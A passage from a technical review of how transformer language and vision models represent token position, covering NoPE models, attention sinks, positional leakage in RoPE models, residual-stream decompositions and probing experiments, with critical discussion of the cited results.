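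More layers strengthen the signal. If a second head averages what the first one wrote, its output at position 99 is the mean of $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots, 1/100$, which is 0.052, compared with 0.010 from the first head. This is a small example of the growing influence of early tokens that Wu and colleagues describe. They also analyse RoPE heads with a single slow plane. The bias toward nearby tokens is much weaker in these heads than in heads with an ALiBi-like penalty, and the influence of early tokens counteracts it as layers accumulate.

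### Language models without positional encoding

Language models can learn word order without positional encoding, which was still surprising in 2022. Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models with no positional encoding alongside others that differed only in their positional scheme (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, 2022). The table shows perplexity on held-out text. The Wikipedia models have 247 million parameters, and those for the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, have 1.3 billion.

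| Scheme | Wikipedia | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 20.97 | 13.10 |
| Learned absolute embeddings | 20.42 | 13.05 |
| Sinusoidal encoding | 20.16 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 |

NoPE finished last in both columns, but on the Pile it was only 0.05 behind learned embeddings. The gap was also small at 125 million parameters (22.15 against 22.04), where ALiBi was well ahead at 19.94. ALiBi's lead over NoPE grew with the length of the text, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. The mask therefore replaces a learned position table almost completely, but it does not replace ALiBi's explicit preference for nearby tokens.

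Haviv and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a token's position from its stream vector after each layer. The probe's accuracy on the NoPE model started at chance, but the model acquired positional information within four layers. By the middle of the network, the probe was about as accurate as it was on the model with learned embeddings. It was more accurate near the start of the text than later on, as expected from a signal like $1/(i+1)$.

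"Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information" conjectures that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. The paper tests this by training models without a causal mask to fill in missing words. Perplexity was about 4 with each of three positional schemes and 147 without any, which fits the proof that unmasked attention by itself ignores order.

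A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling the whole prefix usually replaces the word immediately before the prediction, which would hurt even a model that ignored the order of everything else. A cleaner test would keep that last word in place. A one-layer NoPE model would then make exactly the same prediction as it did before the shuffle. Deeper models could still respond to order, because their first layer adds information to each earlier token about the tokens to its left, and shuffling changes that information.

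*Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises two theoretical papers from 2023. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, a causal transformer without positional encoding (NoPE) can represent both absolute and relative position. They also found that the attention patterns of trained NoPE models resemble those of models with T5's relative bias. Chi and colleagues showed that the variance of the stream vectors changes with position. This variance should shrink, because the average of $i+1$ independent values has $1/(i+1)$ of the variance of one, although *Behind RoPE* describes it as growing. Li, Jiang and colleagues measured such a decrease in Llama-2-7B on random tokens, right after the first layer averages its values (*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, 2026).

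### A preference for nearby tokens

Variance is a property of many texts, whereas a model reads one text at a time. Kim and colleagues show how a second layer can still make use of the effect. They simplify a layer to attention with no learned weights, no MLP and no positional encoding. Each token embedding has length 1, and in the simplest case different embeddings are orthogonal. A token then matches itself with a score of 1 and every earlier token with a score of 0. Since $\exp(1) \approx 2.72$, the first layer produces

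$$x_i' = x_i + \frac{2.72\,x_i + \sum_{k<i} x_k}{2.72 + i}$$

For any earlier token $j$, the dot product of $x_i'$ and $x_j'$ is $2/(2.72+i)$, which does not depend on $j$. But the vectors differ in length. At position 0 the average contains only the token itself, so $x_0'$ is twice the original embedding. At later positions the average mixes many unrelated vectors and adds little length. The squared length is 4 at position 0, 1.58 at position 9 and 1.06 at position 99.

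Normalisation before the second layer makes the scores depend on these lengths, because dividing an early vector by its greater length lowers its dot product with every query. For a query at position 20, the second-layer score is 0.039 with the key at position 0, 0.063 with position 10 and 0.068 with position 19. Nearby keys therefore score slightly higher even with no learned weights. If all the embeddings were identical, every $x_j'$ would have the same length and this difference would disappear, consistent with the repeated-token argument.

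In simulations with random vectors, the pattern became clearer in the third and fourth layers. Scores varied between pairs of tokens at the same offset, which would not happen in a purely relative scheme, and they lacked a symmetry that Kim and colleagues expect of absolute encodings. They then trained a NoPE model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its second-layer scores were also higher for nearby keys, but the effect was much stronger than the simulation with orthogonal vectors predicts, so the learned weights evidently amplify it. The theory does not explain why the first MLP reversed the pattern in the residual stream and the next LayerNorm restored it, and no one else has explained it.

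The same study looked for an absolute-position component in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, which all use RoPE, by averaging attention scores over 1,000 texts and subtracting the mean at each offset. If scores depended only on offset, nothing systematic would remain. This held in the first layer, but later layers had remainders of up to about ±1, compared with typical scores of about −10 to 10. The texts were openings of web documents, so the kinds of words found at each position could have contributed to the remainders. However, first-layer scores come directly from the words, so the lack of a remainder there is evidence against this.

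### How the first token becomes different

Under the causal mask, position 0 is the only position that must give itself all its attention, so each head writes only that token's value there. Trained models amplify this difference into an attention sink.

Yona and colleagues traced the process in Llama-2-7B. In the first layer, a token's query is nearly orthogonal to its own key, so heads attend to other tokens where they can, but the first token has no others. After this layer, the first and later tokens occupy regions of the residual stream that a single MLP neuron can separate perfectly. In the next layer, the MLP's neuron 7890 responds to this difference by adding a very long vector to the stream, which attracts attention from then on. Switching off the neurons that cause this greatly shortened the vectors of both the BOS token and repeated tokens. Li and colleagues independently identified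 neuron 7890 and found that it writes mainly to a few of the stream's coordinates.

If the unmixed value causes the sink, a later token should also become a sink when it can't attend to earlier tokens. Li and colleagues blocked the token at index 10 in Llama-2-7B from attending to earlier tokens, and it did become a sink. Kiya and colleagues did the same to the 16th token in five models. They also tested the rival explanation, that RoPE itself makes the first token a sink, by rotating the first key as if it were at a random later position. The table gives the share of heads whose average attention to a token exceeds 0.3, in texts without a BOS token.

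| Model | First token | First token, key rotated for another position | 16th token | 16th token, forced to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The rotation has little effect on the sink in the four models where the sink is strong, while forcing self-attention creates a new sink. Forcing it only in the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect, and forcing it in middle or late layers produced almost none. Since the rotation test changed only the first token's key, Kiya and colleagues do not rule out some role for RoPE on the query side.

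GPT-2 also develops an attention sink, but through a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes the sink to a learned constant in the queries, the first MLP's processing of the position vector, and the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or relocated the sink. Added position vectors directly mark which token is first, whereas in a RoPE model that information has to come from the mask or the BOS token.

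Researchers dispute how much of the sink depends on position and how much on the BOS token. Ruscio and colleagues call sinks token-anchored. When they moved the BOS token to position 8, the sink appeared there, and when they put a random uncommon token at position 0 of Llama-3.2-1B, the strongest average attention to it fell below 0.05. Kiya and colleagues also found that the sink follows the BOS token, but that ordinary first tokens in Llama-3.2-3B attract nearly as much attention as BOS does. The studies used different models and measures, so the conflict may be smaller than it seems. The results for Mistral fit the token account, and those for the larger Llama models fit both the token and position accounts. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that training can also determine which token becomes the sink. A fixed token that was always near the start during training became the sink,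 but when it was at about the 16th position or later, the first token remained the sink.

A sink also gives other tokens a way to record their position, even if its own value is close to zero. Suppose a head attends uniformly, the first token has value zero and all other values share a common part $u$. The head then writes

$$\frac{i}{i+1}\,W_O u = W_O u - \frac{1}{i+1}\,W_O u$$

This varies with position exactly as the BOS signal does, with the opposite sign.

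### Measuring absolute position in RoPE models

Having found traces of absolute position in trained RoPE models, Ruscio and colleagues tried to determine where they come from. Their test compares two predictions of the score, using 4,000 query-key pairs per head from 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each:

$$s_{ij} \approx f(i-j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{ij} \approx f(i-j) + \beta_1 i + \beta_2 j$$

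A head's leakage is the additional share of variance that the second prediction explains. Since $f$ has a free value for every offset, the two extra terms can add only a straight-line trend in $i+j$. A straight line fits a curve such as $1/(i+1)$ poorly over 256 tokens, so the measure probably understates some kinds of leakage.

To separate the sources, the researchers changed the attention computation without retraining the models. They removed the causal mask, switched off RoPE's rotations, or assigned the rotation frequencies to the wrong coordinates. The table gives the average leakage over all heads.

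| Model | Unchanged | No mask | No rotation | Scrambled frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 | 0.0388 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 | 0.0370 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 | 0.0386 |

Removing the mask leaves between 9 and 35% of the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues attribute what remains to position-dependent content in the residual stream, and what disappears to the mask. Leakage increases without RoPE, which they take to mean that rotations normally obscure the stream's positional content. But leakage is a share of the scores' variance, and removing the mask or RoPE also changes the total variance, so a higher share does not necessarily mean more positional information.

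The next table shows how the leakage falls with the position of the query.

| Model | 0–4 | 5–11 | 12–24 | 25–49 | 50–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no mask | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.254 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, no mask | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.313 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
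| Mistral-7B, no mask | 0.161 | 0.078 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the mask makes a clear difference only for the first five queries. In Qwen, it reduces leakage at every position. The steep decline with position is consistent with an average, which distinguishes later positions less well. Leakage also fell with text length in Llama-3.2-1B once texts exceeded about 80 tokens.

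Ruscio and colleagues link part of the residual stream's contribution with position 0. Under the causal mask, the vector there depends only on the first token. In Llama and Mistral that token is always BOS, so the vector was identical across eight prompts at every layer measured. The architecture guarantees this, so it isn't an independent finding. The vector's large size comes from training. In Llama-3.2-3B, its length grows from about 1 at the input to nearly 600 in the middle layers, about 14 times the typical length elsewhere.

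Qwen has no BOS token, so its position-0 vector varies with the text. In two of the heads that attend to this sink, the first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of their output at position 64. Heads that attend to a sink can therefore copy specific information from it, although the sink held no detectable information about the text's topic.

To test the role of position 0 in Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding with that of a random token. With the mask already removed, this reduced leakage in the first five queries from 0.115 to 0.068, a 40% drop. Replacing the position-0 vector only at layer 11 with an average vector from the middle of the same text reduced leakage by 22%, but doing so at every layer raised it by 28%. They attribute the increase to variation between prompts, which this replacement introduces at a normally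 constant position.

Attempts to localise the leakage failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the stream direction that best predicts position lowered average leakage by 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that read the sink most strongly lowered it by 8%, but disabling 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the stream spreads position over many directions. The 3% drop looks less negligible given their estimate that the stream supplies only 18% of the leakage in this model. A single direction also can't capture a signal that several heads write in different forms.

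### Scores, weights and the missing mask

The explanation of the mask's share rests on the softmax. Even if scores depend only on offset, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp f(i-j)}{\sum_{\delta=0}^{i} \exp f(\delta)}$$

and the denominator has more terms at later positions. This makes the weights depend on absolute position. The regression, however, is defined on scores, which the head computes before the softmax. The denominator cannot change them in the same layer. If the mask affects scores, it has to do so through what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. The two supposed sources would then be one, with the mask creating the differences and the stream carrying them.

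The first layer provides a check, because its scores depend only on the token embeddings and the rotations, so removing the mask should not change its leakage. Yet the reported leakage at layer 0 falls by about half in Mistral, and in Qwen it falls by at least 70% in every layer. The fits may have used attention weights or their logarithms, in which case much of the mask's share would reflect normalisation rather than the residual stream. There could also be an error in the measurement, and the paper does not establish which explanation is correct.

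Its averages are also inconsistent. Without the mask, each layer of Llama-3.2-3B reportedly keeps between 50 and 70% of its leakage. The model's average leakage is the mean over these layers, so the whole model should keep a share in the same range, but the reported share is 35%. For Qwen, the reported shares are 15 to 30% in the layers and 9% in the whole model, and for Mistral they are about 50 to 90% and 12%. The qualitative result, that RoPE models respond to absolute position near the start of a text, is more secure than any division of the leakage into percentages, and it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found in other models with a different method.

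Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two shares is an assumption and that they removed the mask from models trained with it. Removing the mask lets the first token attend to the whole text, so it loses the unmixed value that starts the sink. It also removes the positional information that the mask had caused earlier layers to write into the stream, which the method then counts as the mask's share instead of the stream's. The remaining leakage is therefore a poor estimate of how much position the stream normally carries. Some position should remain, because BOS is still at the start and the text still has two ends.

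The 40% drop has the same weakness. Without the mask, position 0's trajectory through the layers is no longer fixed by its own embedding, so the experiment can't test whether that fixed trajectory carries position. The drop does show that a familiar first token accounts for some of the leakage in the altered model. This suggests that Qwen's remainder may be small simply because Qwen has no BOS token. Ruscio and colleagues instead attribute it to a modified form of RoPE. They attribute the growth of Mistral's remainder in later layers to sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a head can attend. But the original Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens, which can't restrict attention in texts of 256 tokens.

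A better experiment would keep the mask and delete only the position-dependent part of the stream.

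## How much position do trained models' residual streams hold, and in what form?

Averaging the residual stream at each position over many texts isolates the part that depends on position, because the effects of the texts' contents mostly cancel. One can then compare the size and shape of this part between models.

### Splitting the stream into four parts

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the stream vector of text $c$ at position $t$ into

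$$x_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The positional component $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and the context component $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $\mu$. The last part is the remainder. Two-way analysis of variance uses the same split to separate the effects of two factors in an experiment.

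Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 6 and 0 at the two positions of text A, and 2 and 0 at those of text B. The overall average is 2. The positional component is +2 at the first position and −2 at the second, and the context component is +1 for A and −1 for B. Adding these components to the average gives 5 and 1 for text A, which leaves a remainder of +1 and −1 because position changes the coordinate more in A than in B.

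In a language model, the remainder mostly holds information about the individual token, but it also holds any positional information that varies between texts. For example, if a head writes the position where a name last occurred to the residual stream, that position differs from text to text and averages out of $\mathrm{pos}_t$. The positional component therefore captures only the systematic effect of position, and the stream can hold more positional information than this component does.

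### How large is the positional component?

Song and Zhong analysed four language models, using 6,400 texts of 512 tokens for each measurement. They put all the centred vectors $x_{c,t} - \mu$ into the columns of a matrix $M$ and the matching positional components into the columns of $P$. The relative norm is the largest singular value of $P$ divided by that of $M$. The largest singular value measures how far a set of vectors extends along its strongest direction. The table gives the relative norm on OpenWebText.

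| Model | Scheme | Layer 0 (input) | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned absolute | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.075 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned absolute | 0.465 | 0.546 | 0.973 | 0.596 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.297 | 0.589 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.14 |

On Wikipedia text, the summary gives averages of 0.76 for BERT and GPT-2, 0.31 for BLOOM and 0.07 for Llama 2. GPT-2's individual layer values average 0.86, however, so either they or its summary figure must be wrong. On program code, Llama 2 averages 0.21, and GPT-2's layer values average 0.66.

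The ratio can be near 1 even when position makes up little of the stream. Suppose position varies along one direction with a variance of 1, and token content varies along 100 other directions with a variance of 0.5 each. The strongest direction is then purely positional and the ratio is 1, although position accounts for only 2% of the total variance. GPT-2's high values mean that its strongest direction is almost purely positional up to layer 8. The positional component nearly disappears in the last layer. Song and Zhong suggest that this may be because the model no longer needs position just before it outputs a prediction.

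BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vectors, so their ratios at the input reflect only the chance variation that remains after averaging. An average of 6,400 unrelated vectors keeps about $1/\sqrt{6400}$ of their spread, or 0.0125, which is almost exactly BLOOM's ratio. After one layer, BLOOM's ratio is more than ten times higher. This positional information has to come from the tokens' different left contexts.

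Llama 2's low ratio depends on how the analysis treats position 0. Song and Zhong remove the first token of every text because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the results. In the middle layers of the related Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues measured a position-0 vector with about 196 times the squared length of a typical one. All of that squared length lies along one direction, while the other 511 positions spread theirs over many. If Llama 2 is similar, including position 0 would make its direction the strongest in the stream and bring the ratio close to 1.

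The remaining figure for Llama 2 is also hard to interpret. It hardly changes between layers but varies threefold with the kind of text. From layer 1 on, nearly all of the positional component lies along a single direction. Occasional very long vectors at later tokens could explain all of this. If each text had one such vector somewhere in its first 50 positions, always pointing the same way, the ratio would be about $\sqrt{1/50}$, or 0.14. The component would then reflect where these tokens tend to occur, not a signal that changes gradually along the text. Looking at the vectors of individual texts could test this conjecture.

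The models also differ in more than their positional schemes. GPT-2 and BERT have about 124 million parameters and streams of 768 dimensions. BLOOM has 560 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions, and Llama 2 has 7 billion and 4,096. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, and the others to predict the next one. The 512-token texts fill BERT's input but only half of GPT-2's. The results list 13 depths for every model, although BLOOM has 24 layers and Llama 2 has 32. With so few models and so many differences, we cannot tell from the table's ranking how much of the gap comes from the positional scheme.

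### A smooth curve in a few dimensions

The positional component occupies only a small part of the stream. Song and Zhong estimate its rank with a method that separates large singular values from noise. Their estimates, averaged over the layers, are 11 to 12 for GPT-2, 12 to 13 for BERT, about 10 for BLOOM and about 9 for Llama 2. But the method also gives 6 to 8 for BLOOM and Llama 2 at the input, where there is no positional encoding, so a rank of 9 or 10 in these models is weak evidence of a rich positional structure.

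Another measure, the stable rank, divides the total squared length of the components by the squared length along their strongest direction. It is close to 2 in most layers of GPT-2, as it would be for a circle. Plotted along their two main directions, the components also form a spiral that persists through the layers.

Song and Zhong prove that such a shape follows from smoothness. Let $G$ be the matrix of cosines between the positional components, and let $\tilde G$ be $G$ extended by its mirror images, which avoids artificial jumps at the ends of the text. Their theorem states that for any $k$ and $m$ there is a $k$ by $k$ matrix $B$ with

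$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big\|\, G - (FB)(FB)^\top \big\| \;\le\; \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\; \max \big|\Delta^{(m,m)} \tilde G\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, and the columns of $F$ are the $k$ slowest cosine waves. $\Delta^{(m,m)}$ is a discrete derivative of order $m$ in each of the two positions, scaled so that the text has length 1. For $k = 10$ and $m = 2$, the factor in front of the derivative is about 0.001. So if the cosines change gradually with position, a few slow waves reproduce them almost exactly.

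GPT-2's $G$ is smooth. In its two-dimensional cosine transform, the three lowest frequencies in each direction account for 95.4% of the sum of squared coefficients, and the ten lowest account for 99.7%. The original sinusoidal encoding gives a less smooth $G$, because its fast frequencies produce a sharp spike on the diagonal, where each position is paired with itself.

The theorem does not explain why the components are smooth. Regularities in the text, such as typical opening words, are an unlikely cause, because BLOOM's components stay smooth on random tokens, where the ten lowest frequencies still account for 95.6% of the squared coefficients. The training task does affect smoothness. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers of 5 to 10 digits, one character at a time. Its positional components jumped between neighbouring positions, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted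 for only about half of the squared coefficients. A version with RoPE also had irregular components.

Both addition models had accuracies between 8 and 39% on numbers with fewer than five digits. Song and Zhong suspect that the irregular components cause this failure, but the experiment shows only that the two occur together.

Song and Zhong argue that the spiral in GPT-2's residual stream is not simply the original position table carried through the layers unchanged, because the stream vectors become 11 times longer in the first layer and are then nearly orthogonal to the input. However, they compared whole vectors, and a large constant part could hide an unchanged positional part. Yedidia's finding that the helix in layer 2 differs from the one in the table supports their conclusion more directly.

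### Overlap with content and the split of the scores

The context components form clusters. In GPT-2, passages from the same document have an average cosine of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for passages from different documents. Song and Zhong report that these components are nearly orthogonal to the positional ones. This is true of the two models that add position vectors, where the average overlap is about 0.05, but the overlap is 0.15 to 0.16 in BLOOM and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2, above their own random baseline of about 0.1. Two random vectors in Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions also typically have a smaller cosine than in the other models, about 0.016. Occasional vectors with very large norms could also cause this overlap, since they would add the same direction to both averages.

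The decomposition extends the four-term score of the first layer to every layer. With $z = \mathrm{ctx} + \mathrm{resid}$ for everything that is not positional, and ignoring $\mu$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{pos}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^\top W_{QK}\, z_j + z_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathrm{pos}_j + z_i^\top W_{QK}\, z_j$$

Song and Zhong used this to study induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and heads with related attention patterns. The first term dominates when a head attends to neighbouring tokens, and the last term dominates when it attends to identical tokens or to the token after an earlier match. Induction heads therefore find their target by comparing tokens rather than by using a memorised distance.

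The weights show a similar division. In many GPT-2 heads, the query-key matrix looks like the sum of a small block that acts on about 20 positional directions, a diagonal matrix, and noise. If the diagonal entries were all equal and position and content were exactly orthogonal, the two mixed terms would be zero, which would fit the small mixed terms that Kamoda and colleagues measured in the first layer. This description can only be approximate, because a GPT-2 query-key matrix has rank at most 64, while a diagonal matrix with equal nonzero entries has rank 768, so the "noise" has to cancel most of the diagonal matrix.

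Song and Zhong also propose that smoothness explains why so many heads attend to nearby tokens. If the positional score is highest at the current token and changes smoothly, the tokens next to it must score almost as high. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional score peaks at the current token for over 80% of positions, if one adds $\mu$ back to the positional components. But the argument assumes this peak, and smoothness explains only why the neighbouring tokens also score highly.

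### A closer comparison in image models

Vision transformers allow a better-controlled comparison of schemes because they have no causal mask from which a rotary model could learn position. They cut an image into patches, often in a 14 by 14 grid, and treat each patch as a token.

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared four models with learned absolute embeddings and four with RoPE. They measured whether patches that are close on the grid have similar stream vectors, using a rank correlation that is near 1 if they do and near 0 if distance makes no difference. Because neighbouring patches often look alike, they first shuffled the image content among the positions, so any remaining correlation had to come from position.

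A learned-embedding model and a RoPE model trained with the same recipe both reach 84.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. In the learned-embedding model, the grid correlation is 0.57 at the input, rises to 0.84 in the middle layers and ends at 0.38. In the RoPE model, it starts at 0.03, reaches 0.47 by the fifth layer and ends at 0.40. The scheme determines where in the network the grid structure appears, but by the last layer the two residual streams hold about the same amount of it.

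*What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros et al., 2026) found the same contrast between two models trained on unlabelled images. The study trained linear probes to predict a patch's position from its residual stream vector, using microscope images of uniform materials, where the content doesn't distinguish left from right. In DINOv2, which has learned absolute embeddings, position is spread over many coordinates at the input and fades in later layers, though some output coordinates are still almost pure ramps from one side of the image to the other, whatever the image shows. In DINOv3, which uses RoPE, the coordinates become more positional with depth.

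How a model is trained can matter as much as its positional scheme. Pawlowsky and colleagues found much less positional information in the outputs of three models trained with labels or captions, even though one of them, EVA-02, uses RoPE, as DINOv3 does.

### Features for rows and columns

To find out what form position takes in the residual stream, Mannes and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the stream at the input to the third layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary had 3,840 features, and each vector could use 64 of them.

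In the models with learned embeddings, 18 to 24 features responded strongly to particular rows or columns. The main model had 20, most of which covered a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns, and together they formed a coordinate system for the image. The features were active in the same bands for images of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano, even when the patches were shuffled.

Setting the 20 features to zero reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while removing 20 random features left it at 99.1%. Row and column were also represented largely separately. Removing the row features from this model reduced the share of variance in row number that a probe could explain from 99% to 51%, but hardly changed the result for column.

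The stream also holds a good deal of readable position outside these features. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the stream imperfectly, and the 22.9% figure leaves out whatever it missed. When Mannes and colleagues added the missing part back, the probe recovered to between 57 and 93% in the four models. The grid correlation stayed low, at 0.07 to 0.25, so the features do account for the similarity between neighbouring patches.

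The researchers found no comparable features in the two RoPE models they examined. They scored selectivity as a feature's average activation in its most active row or column, divided by its average over the whole image. The positional features of the absolute models averaged 5.2 to 9.8, while no feature in the RoPE models exceeded 3.4. However, the autoencoder worked badly on the RoPE models, which weakens the evidence that they lack such features. In one of them, replacing the stream with the autoencoder's approximation raised the grid correlation by up to 0.21, even with no features removed. In DINOv3, zeroing 22 features lowered the correlation only from 0.95 to 0.86, and position could still be present there as features that this method does not find.

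### Rebuilding position from the edges

The rotations are easier to edit. In these image models, half of each head's rotation planes rotate according to the row and the other half according to the column. Switching off all the rotations reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, so there is no other source of position. Switching off only the row rotations reduced accuracy to chance for the row but left the column mostly readable.

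A rotation affects attention only through the offset between two patches, yet the probes could read absolute rows and columns. Mannes and colleagues attribute this to the border of the image, where a patch has neighbours on only one side. In the fifth layer, a probe identified a patch's row or column 95 to 100% of the time at the edge, but only 14 to 56% of the time at the centre. Each image also has one or more extra tokens that belong to no patch and could serve as landmarks. When attention to these tokens was blocked, the probe was still right 72 to 91% of the time at the edge. The edge thus has a role similar to that of the start of a text in a language model.

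A RoPE model can recover from losing position in early layers because every layer applies the rotations again. With the rotations switched off in only the first six layers, the last layer regained 50 to 71% of the normal grid correlation. The absolute models showed no comparable recovery after their positional features were removed. One recovered slightly in the middle layers but then lost the gain.

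An experiment with ALiBi supports the explanation based on edges. Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the positional encoding of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a two-dimensional ALiBi that measures distance as if the image wrapped around, joining left edge to right and top to bottom. They then trained the altered models to reproduce the original outputs. The new models had less position in their coordinates than the originals at every depth, even though their training targets contained it.

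This is unsurprising because the grid wraps around. Shifting every patch by the same amount leaves all distances unchanged, so the outputs shift with the patches. A patch's vector can therefore encode its absolute position only if the image content reveals it. The researchers also set the four most positional coordinates to zero during training, which probably helped. So the result does not show that ALiBi alone keeps position out of the stream. BLOOM uses ALiBi without wrapping, and its stream has a clear positional component.

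### Readable position and used position

Mannes and colleagues showed that the residual stream can hold position in full, but in a form that the later layers have not learned to use. They shuffled the learned position vectors among the patches, using the same new order for every image. Each place still had its own fixed vector, and a probe trained on the altered model identified the exact place 100% of the time. But neighbouring places no longer had similar vectors, and the grid correlation fell to 0.01. The main model's classification accuracy dropped from 81.2% to 28.5%, almost as low as with no position vectors (24.9%).

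In a more precise test, the researchers exchanged the sparse positional features between patches of the same image, so that each patch carried the coordinates of another. As a control, they took these features from the same patch of a different image, which kept the coordinates correct. The control reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. The exchange within an image reduced it by 24 to 31 points more than the control did, and in one case made the classifier label a coffee pot as a water jug. In one of the models, a probe could still identify 90% of the positions after the exchange.

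Another image model has both learned position vectors and RoPE. Switching off its rotations raised a probe's accuracy at reading position in the fifth layer from 85.1 to 88.6%, but lowered classification accuracy from 80.5 to 37.4%. The position vectors evidently could not replace the rotations. Because the model was trained with rotations, some of the loss might come from the unfamiliar computation. But in models with RoPE alone, rotating patches as if they were in other positions did about as much damage as not rotating them, which suggests that the missing position information is the main cause.

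The recovery in the RoPE models was also only partly useful. With the rotations off in the first six layers, the three models that classify images lost 14 to 33 points of accuracy, despite regaining at least half of the grid correlation. Some of the recovered position does matter to the classifier. In each of these models, Mannes and colleagues chose in advance the head that contributed most to the recovery. Keeping that head's rotations off in the later layers as well lowered accuracy by another 4 to 8 points, more than doing the same to any other head.

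Wang tested language models' use of position by deleting directions from the residual stream. GPT-2's main positional directions come from its position table. Pythia uses RoPE and has no such table, so Wang estimated one from the stream. Wang ran the model on 32 sequences, each a BOS token followed by 127 random tokens, and took the average middle-layer vector at each position minus the average over all positions. This is Song and Zhong's positional component, but using random tokens avoids the risk that certain words appear more often at certain positions. However, averaging over only 32 sequences makes the estimate noisier.

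Wang removed the two strongest directions of each table from the residual stream at every layer. The test text was a random block of tokens followed by an exact repeat. The second column of the results table gives the share of the model's advantage on the repeat that was lost, and the third gives the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Copying lost | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
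| GPT-2 small | 31.3% | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 32.1% | 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 87.9% | 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 68.1% | 9.3 |

Deleting two random directions had almost no effect in any of these models. Deleting the positional directions raised Pythia-6.9B's loss by 9.3 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 11,000, so the model can hardly predict text at all. The larger loss increases in the rotary models therefore may not mean that they depend far more on their positional directions than GPT-2 does.

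A likely reason is that the estimated table includes position 0. If the BOS vector is much longer than the others, as in other rotary models with a strong attention sink, it largely determines the table's strongest direction. Deleting that direction would remove the sink, which many heads rely on, rather than the gradual changes along the text. Repeating the test without position 0, which Song and Zhong left out of their measurements, would separate the two effects.

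The results for GPT-2 do not have this problem in the same form, because its table comes directly from the weights. They show that the strongest positional directions need not be the most important. GPT-2 medium and large hardly depend on them, either because the table's remaining directions are enough or because early layers supply order through the mask.

Wang also deleted a different pair of directions, chosen because many weight matrices read or write them and because they carry much more position than token information. In GPT-2 small, the deletion removed 92.3% of the copying advantage and raised the loss by 1.6 nats. One direction is nearly orthogonal to the plane of the two strongest positional directions, and the other only partly overlaps that plane.

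Wang's map of the weights suggests where GPT-2 small reads its position table. Heads in the second and third layers are aligned with the table more than chance would predict, and almost all other heads are aligned less than chance would predict. This is surprising for the first-layer heads, whose queries and keys are known to align with the strongest position directions. The map combines queries, keys and values, so very low alignment in the values could hide the alignment in the queries and keys. Heads in later layers may align weakly because they use position in the forms that earlier layers have written, which need not resemble the original table.

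## Can a design keep position out of the residual features?

Several designs separate position from content, and most of them keep position out of the values. This limits where position enters, but the residual stream can still pick up positional information because a head's attention weights can depend on position.

### Position vectors for queries and keys only

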